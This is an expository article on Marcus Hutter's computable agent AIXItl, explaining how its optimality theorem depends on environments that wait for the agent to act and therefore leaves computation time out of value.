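# What AIXItl's dominance claim means when the environment waits for the agent

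## Agents and environments that take turns

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and no initial knowledge of its surroundings. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent acts, receives observations and rewards in return, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also described a computable relative, AIXItl. He showed that AIXItl is at least as good, in a sense he defined, as every agent program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t computing steps per action, subject to a condition about what can be proved about the program.

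AIXItl spends about t·2^l steps on each action. Even with l at only 100 bits, that is roughly 10^30 times the limit on the agents it is compared with. The claim that it is at least as good as all these faster agents relies on Hutter's model of interaction, in which the environment waits while the agent computes. The same model underlies AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treats as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

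### Two machines and the tapes between them

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define a policy as a function that maps each history, the ordered list of all past actions and percepts, to the agent's next action. A percept is what the agent receives after an action, and it consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. When a policy is computable, some program p computes it, and one can speak of the program and the policy interchangeably.

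The environment is a second program, q, which computes percepts from the actions taken so far. It includes everything outside the agent, such as the chess opponent, the weather and the person who hands out the rewards. A random environment requires a probability distribution over such programs, but the mechanism is easiest to see with a single program.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes, one step at a time, according to a finite table of rules. Two shared tapes connect the machines. The agent writes actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Heads on the shared tapes move only forwards, so neither machine can take back what it has written. Each machine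 also has its own work tape for calculations, and these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

One exchange between the machines is a cycle. Cycle k runs as follows:

1. The agent computes on its work tape and then writes an action, yₖ, on the action tape.
2. The environment reads yₖ, computes on its own work tape, and writes a percept, xₖ, which contains the reward rₖ and the observation oₖ.
3. The agent reads xₖ, and cycle k+1 begins.

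The model's only timing rule is that a symbol must be on the tape before the other machine reads it. A machine that has read everything written so far can only wait for more. Hutter calls such machines chronological Turing machines. A percept in cycle k can depend on the actions up to yₖ but not on later ones.

Suppose two chess programs share a table of moves. One looks up its move in ten steps. The other counts to 10^30 before looking up the same move. The counting happens on a private work tape that the environment cannot read, and both programs write the same symbols on their action tapes. The environment therefore gives both programs the same replies, and the whole sequence of actions and percepts is identical.

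In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers write that while one machine is computing its next output, "the other one is effectively suspended". They call this arrangement locally synchronous because the agent and the environment each have their own time and interact only by exchanging actions and percepts. Neither knows how long the other took to respond. The agent, for example, does not know whether a percept "was generated within a second or one billion years". Because the real world does not stop while an agent thinks, the paper proposes a model in which the agent and the environment share a clock.

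Hutter's environments are *waiting environments*, which stand still until the agent's action arrives, however long that takes. This holds even when the program q simulates motion. If q simulates a ball that falls one metre per cycle, and the agent computes for a year before it acts, the ball hangs in the air for a year and then drops one metre. *AIXIjs* (2017), the documentation of a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, accordingly measures time by the number of cycles elapsed. Hutter imitates simultaneous moves by withholding yₖ from the environment until xₖ has been output. This deprives the environment of information about the action, but it still waits for the agent in every cycle.

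In this model, a program can take any finite number of steps to compute an action without losing reward. If the computation never finishes, the program never writes its action, so the environment waits forever and no further reward arrives.

*AIXIjs* calls the model "implicitly dualistic" because it separates the agent from the world, whereas any real agent would be embedded in it. A physical computer draws power and gives off heat in the same world it acts on, and time passes in that world while it computes. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, but they mean that experiments cannot run faster than nature allows, and they do not apply this limit to AIXI's own deliberation.

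### Value, and an average over every possible world

How good is a policy? In a single known environment, Hutter's answer is a sum. If the agent's lifetime is m cycles, the value of policy p in environment q is

V(p, q) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

and its future value from cycle k onwards, Vₖ(p, q), is the part of that sum from rₖ to rₘ. Rewards are never negative and have an upper limit, and m is finite. The sum has one term per cycle and none for computing steps.

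Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which each cycle is one move and a win brings a reward of 1. He writes that the best agent tries to win as many games as possible in as short a time as possible. Time here can only mean the number of moves. A player that wins in thirty moves wins twice as many games in the same number of cycles as a player that needs sixty, however long it takes to choose each move.

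When the environment is known, the best policy is easy to define and, in principle, to find, because a finite lifetime with finitely many actions and percepts leaves only finitely many behaviours to compare. AIXI is designed for unknown environments. It treats every program q as a hypothesis about the world and gives it the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so short programs, which describe simple worlds, count for more. This weighted collection is called the universal mixture. Hutter (2005) explains in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the agent learns by discarding every program that would have produced a different percept from the one that arrived, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to a scientist guessing the program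 inside a black box from its inputs and outputs.

A small case shows how the weights work. Imagine that after some history only two programs survive, one of 20 bits and one of 23. The shorter one carries eight times the weight, hence 8/9 of the total. Policy A would collect 10 units of reward in the shorter world and nothing in the longer. Policy B would collect 8 and 40. A's average is about 8.9 and B's about 11.6, so B is the better choice, although A does better in the world that is far more likely. In the actual theory infinitely many programs survive every history, but the averaging is the same:

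true value of p = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · Vₖ(p, q), summed over all q consistent with the history.

Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs turns this into a proper average. Hutter often leaves the division out, since it does not change which policy comes first. The name *true value* distinguishes this quantity from the estimates that programs inside AIXItl give of their own prospects. (Hutter himself uses the word "true" for value in the actual environment, and calls the average over the mixture the ξ-expected reward.)

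Some of the programs in the mixture eventually compute for ever without writing another percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can filter these programs out, so the mixture has to include them, and the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than one. One can read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance about what comes next. The first reading can affect behaviour a good deal. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 but carries a one-half chance each time that the environment ends before giving the reward. If the weight of rewards halves with every cycle, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. An agent waiting for a percept cannot tell whether the environment has ended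 or is just slow.

AIXI is the agent that, in every cycle, takes the first action of a policy with the highest true value. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average under these weights, though it does not earn the most in each individual environment. Hutter uses the same idea to rank policies by intelligence, with AIXI at the top. In this ranking, one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its true value is at least as high after every possible history.

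Hutter deliberately left computing time out of the ranking. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. The instructions for breaking it are short (factor the number, then decrypt), but carrying them out takes an enormous amount of computation. The task still counts as easy for AIXI, because there is very little to learn and the agent needs few cycles to learn it. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computation time as a key insight that made an elegant theory possible. He adds that "in the real world computation time matters, so we invented AIXItl".

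### From AIXI to a bounded agent

AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no program can compute its choices, however long it runs. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If some program computed AIXI's choices, one could build an environment that runs this program as a subroutine and checks each of the agent's actions against it. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever from the first departure onwards.

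This environment is a program, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. In it, AIXI keeps receiving zero reward. Because its predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate, the value it assigns to carrying on approaches zero and eventually falls below w. Departing would earn the full reward in an environment of weight at least w, so it is worth at least w (on a scale where permanent reward is worth 1). The best action is then to depart, which contradicts the assumption that the subroutine computes AIXI's best action. Hence no program can compute it. The proof also relies on the agent waiting for the environment, which has to work through the agent's entire deliberation before it answers.

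Hutter's early accounts describe AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, without any signal that it has done so. Leike and Hutter correct this, showing that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter's book defines it, is not limit-computable. One obstacle is ties, because it is harder to establish that two actions have exactly the same value than to establish which of two unequal values is larger. The other is that the book's definition counts only futures in which the environment never ends. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best, and also counts rewards that arrive before the environment ends, is limit-computable. But Hutter concedes that this kind of convergence is too slow to be of direct practical use.

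Hutter wanted a version of AIXI that finishes computing. He assumes that some program of reasonable length l behaves intelligently while spending a reasonable time t on each cycle, and he calls this assumption the very basis of AI. We don't need to know which program it is if we can construct an agent at least as good as every program within those limits. Ideally, this agent would also keep to the limit t. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, by analogy with probability theory, where no measure computable within a given time is universal for all the others. He therefore allows the agent more time per cycle, enough to run all the roughly 2^l candidates and take the output of the best.

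The limit t therefore applies to the candidates but not to AIXItl. In an environment that waits, AIXItl loses nothing by exceeding the limit, and a candidate that answers in a millisecond is no better off for its speed. This raises the question of what it means to beat every agent that works within a given time limit when slowness has no consequences inside the model.

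## How AIXItl works and what its optimality theorem says

### Why limiting the environments was not enough

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to shrink the universal mixture. Instead of averaging over every program that could be the world, the agent averages only over those that are at most l bits long and need at most t steps. Hutter works this idea out before he rejects it. If ρ stands for one hypothesis about the environment, in the form of a probability distribution over percepts, the time-limited mixture is

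ξᵗˡ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ, summed over all ρ with length at most l and computing time at most t.

An agent that plans with this mixture is computable, and it should do well when a short, fast program can compute the real environment. Hutter thinks many prediction, classification and minimisation tasks are like this. A chess opponent usually is not, because it is complicated and its moves take a lot of computing, and neither is the chemistry of biomolecules.

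The agent plans by brute force, going through every possible sequence of actions and percepts for the next h cycles and taking the action with the best average outcome. With |Y| possible actions and |X| possible percepts, one decision takes about |Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t steps. A planner that already knows the right environment and searches in the same way needs |Y|^h · |X|^h · t steps. The universal agent therefore needs about 2^l times as many steps as each of the informed planners it is meant to rival.

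This is the kind of result Hutter wanted, but the planners are weak competitors. If each side in a chess game has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead for both players means considering 30^8, or about 6.6·10^11, lines of play. Hutter writes that a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit "is a very poor player", and an agent that beats only such players is practically useless. The planners also start from scratch in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any interesting AI system works that way. Hutter (2000) concludes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that time-limited mixtures suit sequence prediction but fail for agents.

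In Hutter's AIXItl, t and l limit the computing time and length of the candidate agents. A candidate's true value still averages over environments of every length and speed. AIXItl is easy to confuse with the rejected construction, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) describes AIXItl as limiting the length and computing time of its environment models.

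### Programs that rate their own actions

AIXItl's candidates are complete agents, and it copies the action of the best one. Hutter calls this a "best vote", as opposed to a weighted majority, in which every hypothesis influences the decision. A candidate may use any method, such as pruning its search, relying on built-in knowledge, or keeping notes on its work tape from one cycle to the next.

Ideally AIXItl would pick the candidate with the highest true value, but true value is uncomputable, so Hutter has each candidate estimate its own. In cycle k, a program p has t steps to output a number wₖ, its *claimed value*, followed by an action yₖ. Its input is the whole history, including the actions AIXItl actually took, since these often came from other candidates. The true value of p after a given history is the expected future reward if p chose every action from then on, even if other candidates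 chose the earlier ones.

If programs could claim whatever they liked, a trivial program that always claimed the largest possible reward would win every vote. Hutter therefore admits only programs that never claim more than their true value. He calls such a program a *valid approximation* and writes the condition as VA(p):

for every cycle k and every history, wₖ ≤ Vₖ(p),

where Vₖ(p) is the true value of p after that history. The condition covers histories that will never occur, so one excessive claim after one absurd sequence of percepts is enough to disqualify a program. It restricts claims in one direction only. A valid approximation can claim far too little, and a claim of 0 is always allowed because rewards are never negative. Katayama points out that AIXItl needs this assumption about rewards although AIXI does not. If a reward of −5 were possible, a program heading straight for it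 would overrate itself by claiming 0.

AIXItl cannot check a program's claim by computing the true value, so it relies on proofs of VA(p) in a fixed formal system. Hutter shows that some provably valid programs make claims arbitrarily close to the value of the best possible policy. Such programs exist because true values can be approximated from below. The procedure lists the environment programs, runs them for longer and longer, and adds a term to a total whenever one of them reproduces the history and later gives a reward. No term is negative, so the running total never exceeds the full sum. A program that does this for a fixed number of steps and claims the total it has reached is therefore valid, and a longer run gives a higher claim. The argument works because Hutter does not divide the true value by the total weight of the environments consistent with the history. That weight also grows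 as the search finds more of them, so the quotient could fall as well as rise.

A proof can sometimes replace the slow process of running environments one by one. Hutter's example is the digits of π, which a short program can compute slowly and a longer program quickly. Short environment programs contribute most to the true value because they have greater weight, even if they are very slow. A candidate can justify claiming a high value without running them if it has a proved lower bound on the reward they give.

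Some candidates could also check their own claims by looking for a proof of their bound in every cycle and outputting w = 0 whenever they find none. Proving VA(p) for such a program is easy, since one only has to recognise the check in its code. However, its claims can fall to 0 from one cycle to the next even when its prospects are as good as before.

### The algorithm

AIXItl has three settings: the time limit t, the length limit l and the proof length l_P. It does the following once, before its first action:

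1. It generates every binary string of length l_P and checks whether the string encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. It puts a timer on each remaining program. If the program has not output its claim and action within t steps of a cycle, AIXItl stops it for that cycle, sets its claim to 0 and gives it an arbitrary action.

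Then, in every cycle, it does this:

4. It runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each one continues from where it stood at the end of the previous cycle, and its output goes to an auxiliary tape that the environment cannot read.
5. It finds the program with the highest claim and writes that program's action on the real action tape.
6. It waits for the percept, adds it to the history and begins the next cycle.

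(Hutter's own list has nine steps because he counts the bookkeeping separately.) AIXItl chooses a program afresh in every cycle, so it doesn't have to stay with the same one and can choose a program it has already rejected a thousand times.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, survive the first two steps, and t is 1,000. The table shows them over two cycles. For readability, values here and in the later example are divided by the total weight of the surviving environments, so a value of 6 means an expected future reward of 6.

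| Cycle | Program | True value | Steps needed | Claim AIXItl records | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 300 | 4 | left |
| 1 | B | 6 | 900 | 6 | right |
| 1 | C | 9 | 1,200 | 0 (stopped) | arbitrary |
| 2 | A | 6 | 300 | 5 | left |
| 2 | B | 4 | 900 | 3 | right |
| 2 | C | 7 | 800 | 7 | wait |

In cycle 1, AIXItl copies B and goes right. A has better prospects than B but can justify a claim of only 4. C has the best prospects and would have claimed 9 after 1,200 steps, but AIXItl stops it at 1,000 steps and records a claim of 0. The environment then returns a percept with a reward of 2. All three programs receive the new history, in which the agent went right, even though A would have gone left. In cycle 2, C finishes in time and claims 7, so AIXItl copies C and waits.

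### Theorem 14

To say that AIXItl is at least as good as its candidates, Hutter needs an order among programs. He cannot use his ranking by true value, because he has no way to compute it, so he defines a second order by claims. A program p is *effectively more or equally intelligent* than p′ if, in every cycle and after every history, p claims at least as much as p′:

wₖ ≥ w′ₖ for all k and all histories.

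This is a partial order. If p claims more after some histories and p′ claims more after others, neither ranks above the other.

Theorem 14, "Optimality of AIXItl", concerns any program p that meets three conditions:

- p is at most l bits long;
- p takes at most t steps per cycle to output its claim and action;
- a proof of VA(p) exists whose length is at most l_P.

AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every such p. It depends on l, t and l_P but not on p. The theorem also gives its costs, where O(…) means "at most a constant times" for large values:

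- length of AIXItl's own program: O(log(l·t·l_P));
- setup time: O(l_P²·2^(l_P));
- computing time per cycle: O(2^l·t).

Hutter remarks that the theorem is easy to see, and the proof is short. Step 1 finds the proof of VA(p), so AIXItl keeps p. p is short enough to pass Step 2 and fast enough that the timer never stops it. AIXItl therefore compares p's claim with the others in every cycle, and the highest claim is at least as large as p's. In this argument, the highest claim counts as AIXItl's own, although AIXItl sends only the action to the environment.

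In the table, AIXItl's claims are 6 and 7. Each is at least as high as the claims of A and B in the same cycle, as the theorem requires. C would have claimed 9 in the first cycle, more than AIXItl's 6, but the theorem does not cover C because C needed more than t steps.

The length bound is small because AIXItl's program consists of fixed code and the numbers t, l and l_P, and writing down a number takes only about as many bits as its logarithm. With l at a million, t at 10^12 and l_P at 10^9, the three numbers take about 90 bits, so AIXItl can be far shorter than most of the programs it runs. The time per cycle is about t·2^l, since AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for t steps each.

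Hutter describes running all short programs as an old, well-known trick and presents the criterion for choosing among them as his contribution. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* he concedes that the factor 2^l is too large for a direct implementation, but adds that there are ways to reduce it. He had been more hopeful about toy problems in 2000, when he noted that Levin search, an older method that tries out programs in a similar way, had solved a variety of problems in practice despite having the same factor.

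### High claims and low rewards

Hutter's order compares programs by the numbers they output about themselves, not by the rewards they receive. AIXItl's number is the highest claim in each cycle, so the theorem would hold whatever happened to AIXItl afterwards. The following example, which follows from the definitions, shows how much a program's claims can differ from its rewards.

Two cycles of the agent's lifetime remain. In expectation over the mixture, digging in the first cycle yields no reward but uncovers a treasure worth 10 that the agent can lift in the second, while picking berries yields 1 in either cycle. Program D digs and then lifts the treasure, and program E picks berries twice.

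In the first cycle, D claims 10 and E claims 2. Both claims are exactly right. AIXItl copies D, digs, and earns a reward of 0. In the second cycle, D outputs the action "lift", but it cannot find a proof of its bound within t steps, so it claims 0. E claims 1. AIXItl copies E and picks berries. Its lifetime ends with a total reward of 1.

D would have collected 10 by itself, and E would have collected 2. AIXItl collects less than either, although no program overrated itself and AIXItl had the highest claim in both cycles. Theorem 14 holds throughout. D's claim of 10 applied only if D kept control, and AIXItl took control away from D after one move.

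AIXItl is therefore not always a valid approximation itself. Under the theorem, its claim in the first cycle is 10, but its true value, given how it will choose in the second cycle, is 1. Each candidate needs a proof that it never overrates itself, but AIXItl does not.

One can say exactly what goes wrong. Suppose that every candidate's claims were steady, in the sense that

wₖ ≤ expected value of (rₖ + wₖ₊₁),

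where rₖ is the reward in cycle k and the candidate chooses the action. A steady claim falls, on average, by no more than the reward that has just come in. AIXItl would then earn at least what it claims, on average over the mixture. To see this, work backwards from the last cycle. There, the winner's claim is at most the reward it expects at once, and AIXItl gets that reward by copying it. One cycle earlier, the winner's claim is at most the reward it expects now plus its own next claim. Its next claim is at most the highest next claim, which AIXItl is already known to earn. The same step works for every earlier cycle. In the example, D breaks the condition, because it goes from 10 to 0 without having received anything.

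If every program's claim equalled its true value, all claims would be steady and switching between programs could only help. The loss comes from claims that are too low at the wrong moment, and valid approximation permits such claims.

A near-copy of D that still claimed 10 in the second cycle would have saved the treasure, and with generous limits AIXItl may well have such a program among its candidates. A program that estimates its value by running the same fixed list of environments in every cycle automatically has steady claims. But the near-copy of D might slightly exceed the limit on program length, running time or proof length. Theorem 14 does not rule this out, so it gives no lower bound on AIXItl's reward.

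Hutter's informal descriptions go further than the theorem. He writes that AIXItl "can do every job as well as" the best agent within the limits, apart from the factor 2^l and the setup time. He also writes that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will do so too. Both statements are about performance, and they follow from Theorem 14 only if the capable program can justify high claims and AIXItl earns what it claims.

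### Hutter's own list of limitations

Hutter lists several limitations directly after the theorem. One is that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. A program might choose excellent actions within t steps but need far longer to prove a good bound on its value. If the program claims 0 in the meantime, AIXItl ranks at least as high in the claims-based order whatever it does, so it need not copy the program. Hutter does not believe that, above a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without any kind of justification. But he grants that it might not be possible to turn this justification into a decent estimate of true value in a reasonable time. A strong chess player usually has reasons for a move, but they rarely amount to a proved lower bound on future reward averaged over all computable worlds.

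Another difficulty is that candidates have to continue strategies that others began. A program may steer the world into a situation that only it can handle, and no other program can then take over profitably until the episode ends. Hutter compares this to chess, where it is hard to take over a stranger's position but easy to bring in a better player for the next game. He expects little trouble where the environment consists of independent episodes. The treasure example shows the opposite failure, in which AIXItl replaces the program in mid-strategy and does worse as a result.

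Some efficient programs may be valid, meaning that they never overrate themselves, but have no proof of this, or only proofs longer than l_P. AIXItl discards these programs at the start, however well they would have performed.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on AIXI and related agents, proves a much stronger result. The universal mixture depends on a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the environment programs and the candidates. The thesis constructs a reference machine on which no program is provably valid, whatever the values of t, l and l_P.

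The construction starts from an ordinary universal machine and adds a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. These standard axioms for the whole numbers also serve here as AIXItl's proof system. In cycle k, the new machine first runs the search for k steps. If the search has found a contradiction, the machine outputs a claim of 2, on a scale where true values never exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the program as usual. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the new machine behaves exactly like the old one. But a proof that some program never claims more than its true value on this machine would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So AIXItl finds no valid programs, not even one written to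 always claim 0, and has none to copy. Theorem 14 remains true on this machine, but only because no program meets its conditions.

This result shows that the number of programs covered by Theorem 14 depends on the reference machine and the proof system, and can be zero. Nobody would choose the machine used here in practice, and the result does not show that AIXItl lacks candidates on an ordinary one.

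The setup time is the remaining item on Hutter's list. A proof of VA(p) has to contain the statement it proves, and that statement contains the code of p, so l_P has to be larger than l and will typically be much larger. With l at 100 and l_P at 1,000, which is modest for a formal proof, the bound on the setup time comes to about 10^307 steps. If t is 10^12, a cycle takes about 10^42 steps, and AIXItl would have to live for some 10^265 cycles before its cycles together took as long as its setup. Hutter accordingly calls the practical significance of the time bound per cycle "somewhat limited". (In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* he gave the setup time as O(l_P·2^(l_P)), without the square. At this scale the difference hardly matters.)

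Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, since there are provably valid programs whose claims are arbitrarily close to the highest true value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* disputes this, calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and proposes a simpler alternative. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that accepts nearly optimal actions is limit-computable, so one can stop its algorithm when the time runs out and use the latest provisional answer. This computable version of AIXI needs no proof search and does converge to AIXI as the time allowance grows. But it has no counterpart to Theorem 14. For any fixed allowance, the provisional answer is not guaranteed to be as good as the action of a clever program that needs only t steps.

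## Where computation time enters the theorem and what waiting makes free

Computing time appears in three places in Theorem 14: the limit t on the programs it covers, the roughly 2^l·t steps AIXItl takes per cycle, and the setup time for the proof search.

All of these are counts of computing steps, whereas value is a sum of rewards, one per cycle. Hutter's model doesn't convert steps into cycles, so no number of steps can shorten that sum or reduce any reward in it.

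### Same actions, same value

The two chess programs that shared a table of moves were one case of a general result. Take any two programs, p and p′, that finish their computation in every cycle and choose the same action after every history. One may need ten steps per cycle and the other 10^30. Then for every environment program q, every cycle k and every history that q could have produced,

Vₖ(p, q) = Vₖ(p′, q).

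The proof goes cycle by cycle. Both programs start from the same history, so both write the same action yₖ, though one writes it later. The percept depends only on the actions on the shared tape, so both programs receive the same percept and reward. Their histories agree again, and the argument repeats until the last cycle. Both programs therefore earn the same total reward.

The values agree for each q, so their averages agree under any weights. The result therefore also holds for random environments and for true value.

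The result follows immediately from the notation in a later paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), which assigns values to policies. A policy is a function, and only the programs that compute a function have running times.

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a thesis that Hutter supervised, turns the average over environments into a numerical score for intelligence:

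Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ and no environment gives a total reward above 1. Legg openly accepts that speed does not count. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds convincing conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg answers that a machine which succeeds in a wide enough range of environments is intelligent, even if it uses a table: "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". A table and a clever algorithm that agree on every history get the same score.

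Legg does suggest including time in a practical version of the score. He would replace K(μ) with a measure that counts running time as well as length, on the grounds that a short program that runs for an enormous time is not particularly simple. But this is the environment's running time, so the change would alter the weights but not the equality above, which holds in each environment separately.

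### Where the limit t comes from

Deadlines ordinarily come from the environment. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, points out that there is little use in spending ten minutes working out what one should have done ten minutes ago. When the environment waits for the agent, the moment for acting never passes, so the time limit t has to come from whoever sets up the comparison. Hutter introduces t as the "reasonable time" that some intelligent program needs per cycle, and adds that there is no need to discuss what "reasonable" means.

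In the earlier example with programs A, B and C, AIXItl stopped C at 1,000 steps and copied B, although nothing happened in the environment at that step. If C had acted alone, the environment would have waited for the 1,200 steps C needed, and its expected reward would have been 9.

AIXItl still needs some time limit, because otherwise a single candidate that ran forever would keep it from acting. But any finite t would prevent that equally well.

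### A budget 2^l times as large

Suppose l is 100, t is 10^12, and the computer performs 10^18 steps per second. A candidate answers within a microsecond, but AIXItl needs about 4·10^16 years to give one answer, nearly three million times the age of the universe. In a waiting environment, it receives the same percept and reward as if it had given that answer in a microsecond.

AIXItl loses no reward during the setup either. Each of Hutter's cycles begins with the agent's action, so the environment produces its first percept only after AIXItl has finished its proof search and written y₁. The agent's lifetime is measured in cycles, so the setup doesn't shorten it.

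It is worth working out what would be left of the theorem if everyone had the same budget. Let AIXItl and its rivals each have B steps per cycle, and ignore the setup and constant factors. AIXItl has to divide its steps among about 2^l candidates, so it can afford a limit of only

t = B / 2^l.

With B at 10^18 and l at 40, t is about 900,000 steps. AIXItl would then have a guarantee against programs of 40 bits, the length of five characters of text, that use up to 900,000 steps, while its actual rivals could use a trillion times as many. Each further bit of program length halves t. With l at 100, t is far less than one step, and the theorem covers no program.

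However large t is, AIXItl uses 2^l times as much computation time, so Theorem 14 never compares it with all the programs that could run in that time. This doesn't matter in a waiting environment, because the extra steps don't reduce AIXItl's reward.

### No reason to stop at a finite limit

AIXItl's claim after a given history is the highest claim among its candidates. Raising any of the three limits, with the history held fixed, can only leave this claim where it was or increase it:

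- A larger l adds longer programs to the candidates and removes none.
- A larger l_P adds programs whose proofs were too long before. (Shorter proofs stay available if one pads them to the new length.)
- A larger t lets every program get at least as far in each cycle. A claim that arrived in time still does, and a claim that arrived too late, which AIXItl recorded as 0, may now count.

(A program could in principle output a negative claim, but it never has a reason to, since a claim of 0 is always valid.)

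So AIXItl with larger limits is at least as intelligent, in Hutter's order by claims, as AIXItl with smaller ones. Raising the limits increases the number of steps, but the delay has no effect on reward as long as it is finite. Someone who wants the most capable version of AIXItl therefore always has a reason to raise t, whether it is already 10^12 or 10^100.

A higher claim can come with a lower reward. In the treasure example, if program D were one bit too long for AIXItl to admit, AIXItl would copy E twice and earn 2. Raising l by one bit admits D, which raises the first claim from 2 to 10 but lowers the total reward to 1. Larger limits can therefore reduce the reward, but the loss comes from switching between programs, not from the additional computing time.

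The simpler computable version of AIXI interrupts Leike and Hutter's algorithm and uses its latest provisional answer. It has no natural stopping point either while the environment waits. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe universal intelligence as a score that, given the right algorithms, improves in principle with more computing power and data.

Katayama goes further and removes both t and l. The resulting agent, UCAI ("Unlimited Computable AI"), plans as AIXI does, by averaging over environment programs. It uses a language in which every program eventually finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus, so it needs no timer.

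That leaves infinitely many programs to average over. UCAI handles them by computing the value of each action digit by digit, starting with the most significant. Long programs have little weight and affect only later digits, so UCAI can stop as soon as the digits show which action is best. If two actions tied for the highest value, it would never stop. Katayama therefore reduces the weight of every program by a tiny random fraction (the suggested scale is 2^(−64)) and proves that UCAI then decides in finite time with probability 1.

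Katayama calls UCAI "more powerful" than AIXItl because it allows a broader class of environment models and programs of any length. The comparison fits the time-limited mixture that Hutter rejected, but not the AIXItl of Theorem 14, which limits candidate agents rather than environment models.

"Powerful" refers to the range of environments, not speed. Katayama proves that each decision takes finite time but gives no bound on it, and notes that the savings from stopping early are unpredictable. Two actions that would tie without the random changes differ only from about the 64th binary digit. To tell them apart, UCAI may have to consider all programs of up to about 64 bits. There can be more than 10^19 of these, and each can run for any finite time. This computation time is not a disadvantage if the environment waits.

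Katayama grants in the paper's conclusion that the time for each step is limited in the real world, and calls a timeout "a natural idea". If a deadline arrives, UCAI can choose at random among the actions that are still tied on the digits computed so far. Katayama expects UCAI to remain more powerful than an agent that allots a fixed time to each of 2^l programs, because UCAI could try more programs before the deadline.

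Katayama's argument is informal, not a theorem, and its deadline differs from AIXItl's t. The deadline comes from the world and applies to the agent's whole deliberation. AIXItl's t limits the time spent on each candidate, so its whole deliberation takes about 2^l times as long.

### Hutter's defence

There is a good case for leaving computing time out of value. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would make it trivial to play perfect chess or solve the hard search problems called NP-complete, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because it is already difficult to define a solution to those problems. Leike and Hutter make the same distinction between games such as chess, go and backgammon and tasks such as predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew.

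Removing any penalty for computation time separates working out the consequences of what one knows from acting well in a world one does not know. People usually face both problems at once, but AIXI is meant to solve the second. If the theory had penalized computation time from the start, it would have been hard to define the ideal that a limited agent falls short of. Hutter says he has reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". He concedes that this may look like moving the problem to another level and that it is not a practical solution, but he considers the reduction a nontrivial result.

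Hutter roughly interprets Theorem 14 to mean that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, then AIXItl is such a solution. It needs the same time as the original solution, up to a constant factor that he calls "unfortunately very large".

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, also present their results this way. Whether a list is correctly sorted does not depend on how long the sorting took. A theorem about a sorting algorithm establishes that the output is correct and separately bounds the number of steps.

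Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is a close relative of AIXItl. If a program A of length ℓ(A) solves a problem whose solutions are easy to check, Levin search solves it too, in at most about 2^(ℓ(A)) times as long as A takes. The definition of a solution leaves out time, and nobody objects to that. Levin's bound is better than AIXItl's because its factor depends on the length of the program that solves the problem. AIXItl runs all of its candidates, so its computation time includes the full factor of 2^l even if the best candidate is only 20 bits long.

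The analogy holds only if the problem stays the same while the algorithm runs, as complexity theorists normally assume. For example, nothing else changes a list while an algorithm is sorting it. Driving a car, one of Hutter's own examples of what a theory of AI has to explain, does not meet this condition, but many worthwhile tasks do.

### Tasks in which the world waits

For the theorem, a real task behaves like a waiting environment if the reward for an answer does not depend on when the answer arrives. In chess without a clock, for example, the position does not change while a player thinks, and a winning move still wins if it is played a year later.

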